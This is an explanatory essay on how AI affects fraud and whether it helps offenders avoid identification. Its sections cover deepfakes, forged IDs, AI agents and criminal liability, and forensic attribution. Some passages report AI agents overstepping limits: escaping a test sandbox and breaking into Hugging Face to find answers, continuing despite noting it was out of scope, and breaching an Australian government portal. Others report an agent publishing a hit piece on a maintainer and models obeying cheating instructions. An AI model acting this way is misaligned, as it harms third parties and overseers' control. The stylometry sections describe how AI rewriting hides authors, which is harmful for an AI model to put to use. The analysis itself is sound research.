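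Some synthetic identities contain a real detail, such as a child's Social Security number. The child may discover the misuse, but perhaps only years later, when applying for credit.

Fraudsters were inventing borrowers on a large scale before generative AI. The US Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cites a consultancy's estimate that synthetic identities cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016. Any such figure depends on guessing which unpaid loans went to people who never existed. Even so, AI's effect has to be judged against fraud that was already profitable without it.

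Know-your-customer checks are meant to stop people from opening accounts under invented identities. According to the US Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges generally ask for a government-issued document to prevent money laundering, and many accept a scan or photograph of it. A thorough check confirms that the document is genuine, that its details belong to a real person and that the applicant is that person. Someone using a stolen identity has real details and only has to pass as their owner. A wholly invented person doesn't appear in any official register, so a bank that checks one should reject the application, but a bank that looks only at the image of the document may not notice.

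Checks can also continue after an account opens. Hong Kong makes buyers of prepaid SIM cards register their identity, and staff manually check some applications after the system has accepted them. By the end of August 2025, phone companies had rejected about 5.2 million cards and cancelled the registration of another 3.67 million, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, an October 2025 reply to a legislator's question about fraud. Many of those customers may simply have filled in the form badly.

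### Imitating someone the victim trusts

The best-known deepfake fraud happened in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues. He had been suspicious, but the call reassured him. Fortune (2024) reported that he made 15 transfers totaling $25.6 million.

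A later reply to a legislator, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* of June 2024, makes the technology look less impressive. Without naming Arup, it reports that police believed the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings, so the false finance chief could not answer questions. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message.

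The deepfake mattered because it overcame the employee's doubts. It did little to hide the fraudsters, who otherwise communicated by email and text, which reveal no face or voice. Without the call, police would have had even less to examine, but the employee might not have paid. The money went to five local bank accounts, and the video did nothing to disguise who had opened them. In June 2024 police were still investigating and the government reported no arrests, but the deepfake is unlikely to be the reason.

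Impersonation over a messaging app can bring in even more money. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes how scammers posed as a company's chairman on WhatsApp and tricked its chief executive into transferring $36.3 million for a fake acquisition.

American prosecutors allege a longer-running fraud in a case made public in November 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) accuses Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of taking part. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's new name for AI. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment says the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and cost companies more than $129 million. A caller imitating a chief executive's voice or face would tell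 an employee about a confidential deal, then refer the employee to lawyers at a large firm, whom the conspirators also impersonated. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in Britain, and in November all three were awaiting extradition.

Soall allegedly played the lawyers. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026; losses in Australian dollars) reports that he kept a script titled "lawyer call", with lines to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. Keeping an employee quiet until the money has gone counts as capability. The imitated voices may also have disguised the callers, but people still had to hold the conversations, and one of them apparently left a written record.

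*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes an employee of a New York investment firm who was deceived into authorising a $2.85 million transfer in October 2024. The firm's operations department stopped the transfer even though nobody knew who the callers were.

The US Department of Justice's announcement does not explain how investigators found the three men. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds that the announcement does not name the software or say whether any money has been recovered. But prosecutors accuse two of the three of laundering the proceeds, which suggests that investigators traced the men at least partly through the money. Hazan, who had a 2008 conviction for conspiracy to commit bank fraud, allegedly boasted that he had laundered more than $400 million in three years, which a cloned voice would not have helped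 him do.

### Hiding behind a false face

Forged identity documents come closer to serving only to hide the criminal. A fraudster who didn't fear arrest could usually receive stolen money in an account under his own name. He might still want forged documents if banks had closed his accounts or if he needed dozens of accounts, so the documents also give him some capability beyond concealment.

OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of fake passports and driving licences. Its creator, a Ukrainian named Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026. Between about 2021 and 2024, customers generated at least 10,000 documents, including passports for some 56 countries besides the United States, and could order up to 1,000 at a time. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* found that the site charged $15 a picture. Nazarenko agreed to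 forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, equal to 80,000 documents at that price, so the real number may be well above 10,000.

It is uncertain how much AI had to do with this. The site claimed to use "neural networks", but the Justice Department did not mention AI in its announcement. Criminals could buy forged documents long before, so the software mainly made them cheaper and faster to get. The lower price still matters to the view that AI mainly helps criminals avoid being traced, because offenders who would never have paid a skilled forger can now afford a disguise.

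The pictures worked at least once. *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a post on the trade blog Frank on Fraud, reports that the 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox bought a fake British passport and passed an identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX on his first try. His story appeared in February 2024. By that June, undercover FBI agents had bought five documents from the site, and in September 2025 Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States. Nazarenko had to sell to strangers to make money, and he could not tell which of them were agents.

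His customers may have avoided being caught. They paid in cryptocurrency, and the announcement mentions no charges against any of them. But some may be in custody for other crimes, and others may never have used the pictures they bought. Nobody has published a count of how many were caught, although what happened to thousands of buyers of false identities would be a better test of the concealment view than what happened to their supplier.

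Hong Kong police suspected a gang of stealing people's identities and using AI face-swapping software in identity checks to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The false face helped to get each loan approved and also hid who was borrowing. The Hong Kong Government reported that an investigation based on intelligence led to the arrest of nine people, including the alleged mastermind, in August 2023. The loans came to HK$200,000, or less than US$3,000 for each person arrested.

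In a third case, the deepfake's only purpose was to hide a crime. According to Frank on Fraud's *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud*, the human resources department at Telekom Malaysia wanted an exit interview with an employee who had in fact left nearly five years earlier. His bosses allegedly recruited an impostor to take the call and, when the interviewer asked for video, gave him software that put the former employee's face over his own. The call led to the exposure of an alleged $20 million fraud, and US prosecutors charged three employees. This counts as concealment uplift by the test used here, although it backfired. A company deceived by such a call would not know there was a fraud to report.

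### North Korea's remote workers

For years, North Korean programmers living in countries such as China and Russia have taken remote jobs at American companies under false names. The state keeps most of their pay. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) cites the US Treasury's view that the schemes rely on fraudulent documents, stolen identities and fabricated personas, and bring in hundreds of millions of dollars.

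AI helps these workers disguise who they are and do their jobs. An earlier US indictment, described by SecurityWeek, listed deepfake identities among the ways workers masked their origins in a network that made at least $88 million over six years. Anthropic's 2025 threat report described North Koreans who used Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the work, including some who could not write basic code or professional English without it.

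When AI helps these workers do their jobs, it plainly adds to their capability. The false identity is harder to classify. Sanctions bar American companies from employing these workers, so they would need a false name and nationality to get hired even if nobody could ever arrest them. The false identity also hides them afterwards, but a programmer in China whose own government sent him there has little to fear from an American court.

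Identities used in fraud are often stolen rather than synthetic. One remote IT worker scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to place workers at more than 100 companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Someone whose identity is stolen this way may later receive a tax demand for wages they never earned, and complain.

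The schemes also need somebody in the United States, because a language model can write the worker's code but can't receive the employer's laptop. The employer posts the laptop to what it thinks is the new worker's home, where a paid helper keeps it running so that the worker can control it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of such machines a laptop farm. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

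So the people who go to prison are mostly the helpers. The US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports eight sentencings of American laptop farmers within five months. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes a broker in stolen American identities who was sentenced to five years. Alongside the Texas searches, prosecutors announced charges against 14 people. Two of them, both Americans, were under arrest. InternetUA's *США викрили мережу фіктивних IT-працівників КНДР, які проникали в американські компанії* (2026) reports that ten of the others were believed to be in China. Investigators had identified them despite the false names but could not reach them.

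### Where the money leads

Investigators can still trace money that passes through an account in an invented name, because each later step towards spending it may involve another identity check, a camera or an accomplice. Proceeds of the alleged $129 million fraud went to banks in at least seven countries and then into cryptocurrency, but prosecutors still charged the men they say laundered the money. The pay of North Korea's programmers also passes through cryptocurrency, and the US Treasury accuses two Russians of converting millions of dollars of it (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

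In many frauds, the money goes first to a mule, someone who lets criminals use their bank account, often for a fee. Hong Kong's figures give an idea of how often this leads police to a person. In the first eight months of 2025, its officers arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering, about 70% of them mules. The Standard's *Mainland students lose 75m in phone scams* (2025) puts the number of fraud reports in the same period at 28,379.

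| Hong Kong, January to August 2025 | Number | Per 100 fraud reports |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests for fraud and money laundering | 4,906 | 17 |
| Mules (about 70%) | about 3,430 | 12 |
| Everyone else | about 1,470 | 5 |

These ratios are rough because some arrests relate to earlier frauds, one fraud can use several mules (the Arup money went to five accounts), and an arrest may not lead to a conviction. A joint operation by several Asia-Pacific police forces in April 2025 had a similar ratio, with 1,858 arrests over about 9,200 frauds. It intercepted about HK$160 million of the HK$1.5 billion that victims had lost, or 11%.

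Both ratios are far higher than the charge rate for fraud in England and Wales, which was about one charge for every 220 recorded offences. Part of the gap arises because an arrest requires less evidence than a charge. The rest may come from Hong Kong's policy of going after money mules, who have been receiving longer sentences from the courts. Following the money does lead to people, but most of them are the members of the scheme who are easiest to replace.

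This could support the concealment view. If gangs opened accounts with synthetic identities instead of recruiting mules, the largest group detectives now arrest would disappear from the figures. The fall in arrests would overstate the benefit to the organisers, because the accounts were never in their names. They would still be safer, because there would be no mule to tell the police who had recruited him.

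There is little sign that this has happened. In 2025 the Hong Kong Government wrote that most fraud there still used mule accounts. The following June, Hong Kong police arrested 69 people over the laundering of HK$200 million through such accounts (Yu, 2026, *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud*). Gangs apparently still think paying real people is worth the risk that one will inform on them. The launderers and forgers on the forum that Sundriyal and colleagues studied also hardly mentioned AI.

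Police sometimes reach the organisers behind the mules. In October 2024, they dismantled a triad-run syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to lure victims across Asia into fake cryptocurrency investments. The case involved more than HK$360 million, and the Hong Kong Government said the 27 people arrested included masterminds. Even with AI, an operation of that size needed staff.

None of this shows whether using AI changes an individual fraudster's chance of being caught. Hong Kong's police do not break down their arrests by type of deception, so nobody can compare arrest rates for fraudsters who used deepfakes with rates for those who didn't.

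### What the official totals count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center began reporting AI-related fraud separately in its figures for 2025. The averages below are calculated from the totals given by SecureWorld.

| 2025 complaints to the FBI | AI-related | All |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 |
| Reported losses | $893 million | $20.9 billion |
| Average loss | about $39,900 | about $20,700 |

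AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses. The higher average loss does not mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can take, because investment fraud, in which losses tend to be large, accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI's category includes fake social profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos of public figures or loved ones. It therefore covers both a daughter's cloned voice, which persuades the victim, and a forged passport, which may hide the offender.

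Better headings would not solve the problem, because the information comes from victims. Suppose a romance fraudster wins a woman's trust with a deepfake video and receives her money in an account opened with an AI-made passport. She saw the video, and if she mentions it in her complaint, her whole loss goes into the AI total. Only the bank has the passport, and it may not know the document is false. If the fraudster had used AI only for the passport, her complaint would not count as AI-related. When someone uses a synthetic identity to get a fraudulent loan from a bank, there may be no complaint at all.

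Complaint totals are therefore skewed towards impersonation whatever offenders actually do, so they aren't evidence for the capability view. They also don't show who was caught. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI accepts that the totals may be too low. They may also include some frauds that didn't involve AI, since a victim can mistake a skilled human impersonator on the telephone for AI.

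Growth figures from the identity-checking industry need more caution. In 2024, a Hong Kong legislator cited an unnamed study reporting that deepfake scams there had increased tenfold in a year. The police, who began counting cases in 2023, had recorded three by the end of May 2024. Companies that sell identity checks publish many such figures. They may count every suspicious application their software rejects, whether or not a fraud would have followed, and they sell more when customers are worried. Frank on Fraud goes further, asserting that almost all fraud now involves some form of AI.

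Official counts can also be implausibly low. According to a paper submitted to the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026), police recorded no deepfake scams among 11,565 technology crimes between January and May 2026. A victim who never learns that the face on the screen was fake will report an ordinary romance fraud, and the police will record it as one.

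## AI agents between the offender and the act

Fraudsters with false identities still needed people to receive laptops and move money, and the police often caught those people first. An AI agent could do some of this work itself or hire strangers to do it. Either would put more distance between the offender and the crime.

Acting through an AI agent can protect an offender in two ways. Investigators may find out what the agent did but not who was running it. Or they may know who was running it but be unable to show that this person intended the crime or knew about it. Better tracing can solve the first problem, but the second is a legal one, and solving it usually requires a record of the person's instructions or a change in the law.

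### Crimes that an agent organises

*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, by Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp, examines both kinds of break, mostly under English law. Its introduction highlights three scenarios.

In one case, an agent goes beyond a lawful instruction. A user tells it to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people on a freelance site to register the company and hold the meetings. The user did not want a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the law cannot punish software. If the people it hired didn't know about the crime either, the result is a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for machines whose behaviour their manufacturers cannot predict or control.

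In another case, the user is anonymous. Police cannot charge him if they cannot find him, and without seeing his instructions, they cannot tell whether the agent exceeded them. That doubt can also protect the developer from legal liability, because it is hard to blame a faulty model when the user may have ordered the crime.

In the last scenario, a team of agents divides up a job and hires people for parts of it. One person rents a van, another drives it to an address, and a third gives a lesson in picking locks. Krook compares this to terrorist cells, in which each branch knows only its own task. A user who wanted the crime is still guilty. But if the user had a lawful aim and the agents' interactions produced the crime, intent is very hard to find anywhere, and agents from several developers may have taken part.

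The full analysis adds a user who deliberately orders a crime and a group of users who give instructions together. Krook asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired helper would be liable in each of the five cases. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no.

These numbers make the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine negative answers concern the AI agent, which current law cannot hold liable in any of the cases. Another concerns the anonymous user, who may be plainly guilty but hard to find. A victim also needs only one liable person, not four, and the count doesn't show how often each case arises.

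### Unwitting helpers before AI

Criminals used unwitting people to commit crimes long before they could use software. English law calls such a person an innocent agent and treats whoever used them as having committed the crime. In a sixteenth-century case that Krook retells, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although his wife had passed on the poison.

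The Arup employee who paid the fraudsters was also an unwitting helper, and existing legal theory was enough to show that the fraudsters were to blame. The same reasoning applies to an offender who uses an AI agent to hire strangers. He can be held as guilty as if he had hired them himself, if investigators can find him and prove what he intended.

Helpers cannot always escape blame by not asking questions. Under a 1950 English ruling, a person who assists a crime must know "the essential matters" that make it one, but Krook notes that wilful ignorance may be enough. According to Just Security, most ordinary US criminal statutes require a defendant to have acted "knowingly", which means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not necessarily that it was illegal. Wilful blindness can also meet this requirement. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described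 it as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

This rule limits the excuse for users too. It could cover someone who sees signs that his agent is defrauding people and switches off its reports to avoid reading them, but not someone who gave the agent a lawful task and suspected nothing. The second user's victims may have nobody to hold responsible, but he wasn't a criminal looking for cover, so his case is little evidence of whether AI helps criminals hide. It matters to the concealment view mainly because a real offender can pretend to be in his position and claim that the agent acted on its own.

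Under English law, an offender whose AI agent does something worse than he wanted may also escape liability for the worse crime. Krook relies on an older rule under which an offender could be liable just because he foresaw that crime as a possibility. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and a jury may now treat foresight only as evidence of intent.

### Proposals to close the gap

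Krook would make each of the people around an agent answer for more:

- Users would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent or carelessness, for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing a model's safety rules would become an offence.
- People who take jobs from agents would also be strictly liable for common-knowledge risks, and might owe a duty to check what they are being asked to do.
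- Developers would be strictly liable for harms serious enough to threaten society as a whole. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its systems and practices, as Australian law allows, instead of looking for one guilty executive.

The model for user liability is the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was not at fault. The comparison works best for an agent already known to misbehave. If an agent has never done anything harmful, its user has no warning, and Krook concedes that the user might then escape liability. An offence of bypassing safety rules could also apply to researchers who bypass them to find weaknesses.

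Krook rejects punishing the agent, since a user could open a new account and repeat the crime. Requiring a person to approve every decision would be impractical because an agent can make hundreds.

These reforms would mostly make it easier to hold operators legally responsible for what their agents do. Under strict liability, a prosecutor does not have to prove what the operator intended, but still has to find the operator. Identifiers that tie each agent to a person are meant to solve that problem.

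### When intermediaries hide an offender and when they expose him

Whether an intermediary protects an offender depends on what information it holds about him. Suppose investigators must follow four links, from an agent's internet address to the agent's hosting company, then to a customer account, a payment and a named person. If they have a 90% chance of establishing each link, they have a 66% chance of establishing all four (0.9⁴). If the offender then adds a proxy, a shell company and a rented account, and investigators have a 70% chance of getting past each, their overall chance falls to 23% (0.9⁴ × 0.7³).

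Suppose three people each know who the offender is, and each has a 30% chance of identifying him to the police. The chance that none of them does is 0.7³, or 34%, so the chance that at least one does is 66%, the same as for the four-link trail. But here every extra person raises that chance, and with six people it would be 88%.

The first calculation applies to cases where each party can be linked only to the ones next to it, as when an attack passes through a series of hijacked devices or an agent runs on a server rented under a false name. The second applies to gangs whose members have met, money mules recruited in person, and companies that each hold the offender's real payment details.

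An agent therefore hides an offender best when it replaces someone who knows him. If he needs help with physical tasks, the agent can hire strangers, and the chance of tracing him then combines the two calculations. In this example, any of three strangers can lead police to the account that hired them, again with a 0.3 chance each. Police must then trace the account to a payment card and the card to its real owner, with a 0.7 chance of success at each step.

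| Who helps the offender | Calculation | Chance that police identify him through the helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Three accomplices who know him | 1 − 0.7³ | 66% |
| Three strangers hired by his agent | (1 − 0.7³) × 0.7 × 0.7 | 32% |
| Nobody | – | 0% |

On these invented figures, hiring through an agent halves the risk from accomplices, but an offender who used to work alone would take on a new risk of 32%. Krook points out that the user has to give the agent card details or a login before it can hire anyone, and that a hired helper may be the only person the police can identify. The agent's messages to that helper could also reveal what the user wanted. On RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people for physical jobs, one agent asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" and gave the time and place to meet him.

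These calculations treat the chances as independent, but they often aren't. If one false name deceives all three parties who could identify the offender, they may all fail together, and his risk could be as low as 30% instead of 66%.

### Distance from the act

Using an AI agent might also make people more willing to commit a crime by making it feel less like their own doing. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* treated this sense of distance together with the lower chance of being identified, but a set of experiments comes close to testing distance alone.

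*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a common laboratory test of honesty. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and received one US cent for each point they reported, whether or not the report was true. An honest participant would make about 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would make 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them under one of three kinds of instruction. In the second study, 801 people chose whether to use the machine, and the results were similar among those who did.

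| How the participant reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Honesty fell most when participants could get the machine to cheat without saying how. They faced no punishment for cheating under any of the arrangements. Köbis and colleagues explain the result by moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Being seen as dishonest is a little like being caught, so the experiments don't entirely rule out concealment as a motive. But they show that distance from the act can make cheating easier even when it doesn't protect anyone from arrest.

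Acting through an AI agent may lead someone to commit a crime he would not have committed with his own hands. This effect doesn't fit neatly into either capability or concealment uplift, because it gives the offender no new skill and doesn't hide him. It would increase the amount of crime without making any single crime harder to trace.

Participants didn't seem to look for an excuse to cheat, though. About half the people in the second study chose the machine whichever kind of instruction was on offer, although the researchers had expected more to choose it when its instructions were vague.

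How much AI helps an offender also depends on the alternative, because an offender who wants distance from the act could ask another person to commit it. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model, and the researchers found no clear evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more than the human. A fourth study used a tax game in which participants reported their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Participants told AI models to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% when they instructed a human.

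The larger difference was that the AI models obeyed more often. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's message reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. A more obedient accomplice adds to an offender's capability, since the offender would want one even with no risk of being caught.

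The models in these experiments, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and what people do for 25 cents is a poor guide to what they would do for $25,000. Köbis and colleagues also mention that delegating to machines might increase cheating by less than their results suggest, because it may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

### Agents whose operators were unknown

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because contributions had to come from people. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

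*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of acts by an agent: deviant acts break expectations, unlawful acts break rules of any kind, and criminal acts break criminal law. The post was deviant and may have been unlawful if it was defamatory, but the published accounts do not describe it as a crime.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh called the agent untraceable. He and a reader worked out from its public activity that it had run for 59 hours without a break and had published the hit piece eight hours in. That was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't show whose software it was. Shambaugh also looked for clues in the times of day when the agent was active, but thought the pattern mostly reflected when the Americans it was replying to were awake.

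The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment", apologised, and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. He had given the agent a written personality that told it to have strong opinions and not to back down. He did not explain why he let it run for six more days after the post went up. Shambaugh believed the post was unplanned. The agent has since stopped posting on GitHub, where it had offered its code. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists its operator as unknown.

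"Untraceable" here means that a private citizen couldn't trace the agent. None of the published reports mentions a court order to GitHub or to an AI company, either of which might hold account details. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that none of them could see everything the agent did, which made it harder for any one company to notice a problem. But this may have made him easier to identify, since he had accounts with several companies and a real name or payment card at any one of them could be enough.

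Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems. It had told the police but, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, did not know who was responsible. The break-in later raised a difficult legal question.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert. On 20 July, the company found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly the next day. During an internal test, the agents had escaped from their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

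OpenAI's records also helped to show that the agents had gone beyond their orders. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's note that the attack was "outside intended scope" and reports that the agent then decided to continue because other agents were doing the same. A user who falsely claimed that his agent had acted on its own might have trouble producing notes like these.

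Knowing that the agents were OpenAI's did not establish that anyone had committed a crime. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* observes that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer misuse law and raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing such a system should be an offence. Other legal duties don't depend on intent. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) concludes that under British and European data protection law, a company must report a breach in the same way whether or not a human attacker caused it.

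The gap exists at more than one company. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests.

In Australia, it took longer to find out that an agent was responsible. Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending broke into a government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI says it discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days later. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that officials first heard of the break-in almost three months after it happened. OpenAI apologised in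 September, but some experts wanted the company charged, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

In each of these cases, the operator eventually came forward. A company with customers and regulators has reasons to do so that a criminal lacks. But no one has yet been publicly named as the operator of the agents that broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. These incidents therefore show that a victim may not know who ran an agent, but they are weak evidence of how long a criminal could hide this from investigators with legal powers.

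Agents run by criminals don't always cover their tracks well. Google's threat researchers studied an automated attack tool used by Russian-speaking hackers and found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Using many agents also doesn't necessarily mislead investigators about how many people are involved. Acronis' *BOSSAI* attributes a campaign by twelve agents against organisations in 11 countries to a single operator.

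## Forensic attribution of text, code and media

When an offender leaves behind a threatening email, malware or a recorded call, investigators may ask any of three questions about its origin, and each needs a different method.

| Question | Usual method | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI make this? | Software that has learned how AI output differs from human work | Which model made it, and for whom |
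| Which model made it? | Software trained on samples labelled by model | Which of the model's users asked for it |
| Which person was behind it? | Comparison with the style or content of known people's work | Whether that person committed the crime |

Knowing that AI wrote a blackmail letter hardly narrows the list of suspects, because so many people use AI. It can also be hard to tell whether AI wrote the letter. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that software can distinguish AI writing from human writing, but does worse when AI has revised a person's writing.

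Identifying the model is more useful, because investigators then know which company might hold records. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy in identifying which of 20 models wrote a piece of code. That test used a fixed list of models, but an offender might use one that isn't on any list. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) investigates whether a forger can rewrite a text so that a classifier attributes it to a model of the forger's choice. If that works, investigators could ask the wrong company for its logs.

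### How stylometry works

Stylometry tries to answer the third question from a writer's habits. A typical comparison has five steps:

1. Collect writing that certainly comes from each suspect, preferably of the same kind as the disputed text, since people write differently in emails and in essays.
2. Turn each text into numbers. Common measures include the average sentence length and how often the writer uses commas, contractions and function words such as "the" and "of".
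3. Build a profile of each suspect from these numbers, or train a program to tell the suspects apart.
4. Find the profile that the disputed text most resembles.
5. Decide whether the resemblance is close enough to name anyone.

In many laboratory tests, the researchers know that one of the candidates wrote the text, so the program only has to choose among them. Detectives rarely know that the culprit is on their list, so laboratory accuracy is usually the most they can expect.

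### What AI rewriting hides

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested how well stylometry works after AI has rewritten a text. They used blog posts, emails from the energy company Enron and Reuters news articles, all from before generative AI. They had a small AI model rewrite messages to make them clearer and more professional, then tried to identify the authors with two programs. One counted words and short sequences of letters, and the other, LUAR, was a neural network designed to recognise authors.

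| Writing | Right by pure chance | LUAR, before and after rewriting | Word and letter counts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, 50 authors | 2% | 81.5% → 15.0% | 81.0% → 42.5% |
| Emails, 20 authors | 5% | 71.3% → 18.8% | 93.8% → 65.1% |
| News, 25 authors | 4% | 71.0% → 70.0% | 91.0% → 81.0% |

Rewriting made LUAR far less accurate on blogs and emails. It made almost no difference on news, where each journalist covered a particular subject and LUAR could still identify the author from the subject. Rewriting with two commercial assistants, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, lowered LUAR's accuracy on blogs and emails by 52 to 61 percentage points, nearly as much as rewriting with the small model. Correcting only the grammar had a much smaller effect.

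In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough for LUAR to identify every author. With rewritten messages, its accuracy levelled off at about 50% as more text was added, which is still ten times better than chance.

The simpler program also kept much of its accuracy after rewriting, naming the right blogger 42.5% of the time, probably because some of the words it counted reflected what people wrote about. A detective can use whichever program works better, so LUAR's results alone exaggerate how well rewriting hides an author. Malik and Awan also trained both programs only on original writing. An investigator who suspected AI had rewritten a message could train a program on rewritten samples from each suspect, which might recover some of the lost accuracy.

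Newer models also remove a lot of personal style. Van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models changed each feature in the same direction. For example, they used fewer function words and first-person pronouns and a more varied vocabulary. Using style alone, he could match rewritten stories to their originals 14.3% of the time for GPT-5.4 and hardly more often than chance for the other two. The stories kept most of their meaning, though, so someone comparing their content would probably have matched many more.

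*ECHO* (2026) measured how much information style and content each contributed to an attack that links anonymous peer reviews to papers submitted to the same process. One bit of information is enough to halve a field of equally likely candidates. Heavy AI rewriting reduced the information from style from 0.43 bits to 0.17, but reduced the information from content only from 1.12 bits to 1.09. The attack ranked the correct paper in its top ten 63.4% of the time before rewriting and 49.7% afterwards, compared with 5.3% for random guessing.

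These averages may not apply to a particular offender. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most studies report broad statistics, which are a poor guide to how well paraphrasing hides an individual. Someone with unusual writing habits may be easier to recognise after rewriting than the average suggests, and he can't easily check whether he is.

### Programmers' habits

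Code has style too, since programmers differ in how they name things, how often they write comments and how they structure a program. Analysts can also compare what programs do when they run. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) describes an earlier study in which researchers identified who wrote programming-contest entries with 94% accuracy among 1,600 people. Contest entries suit this method because each normally has one author, whereas malware often has several and may include code copied from other people.

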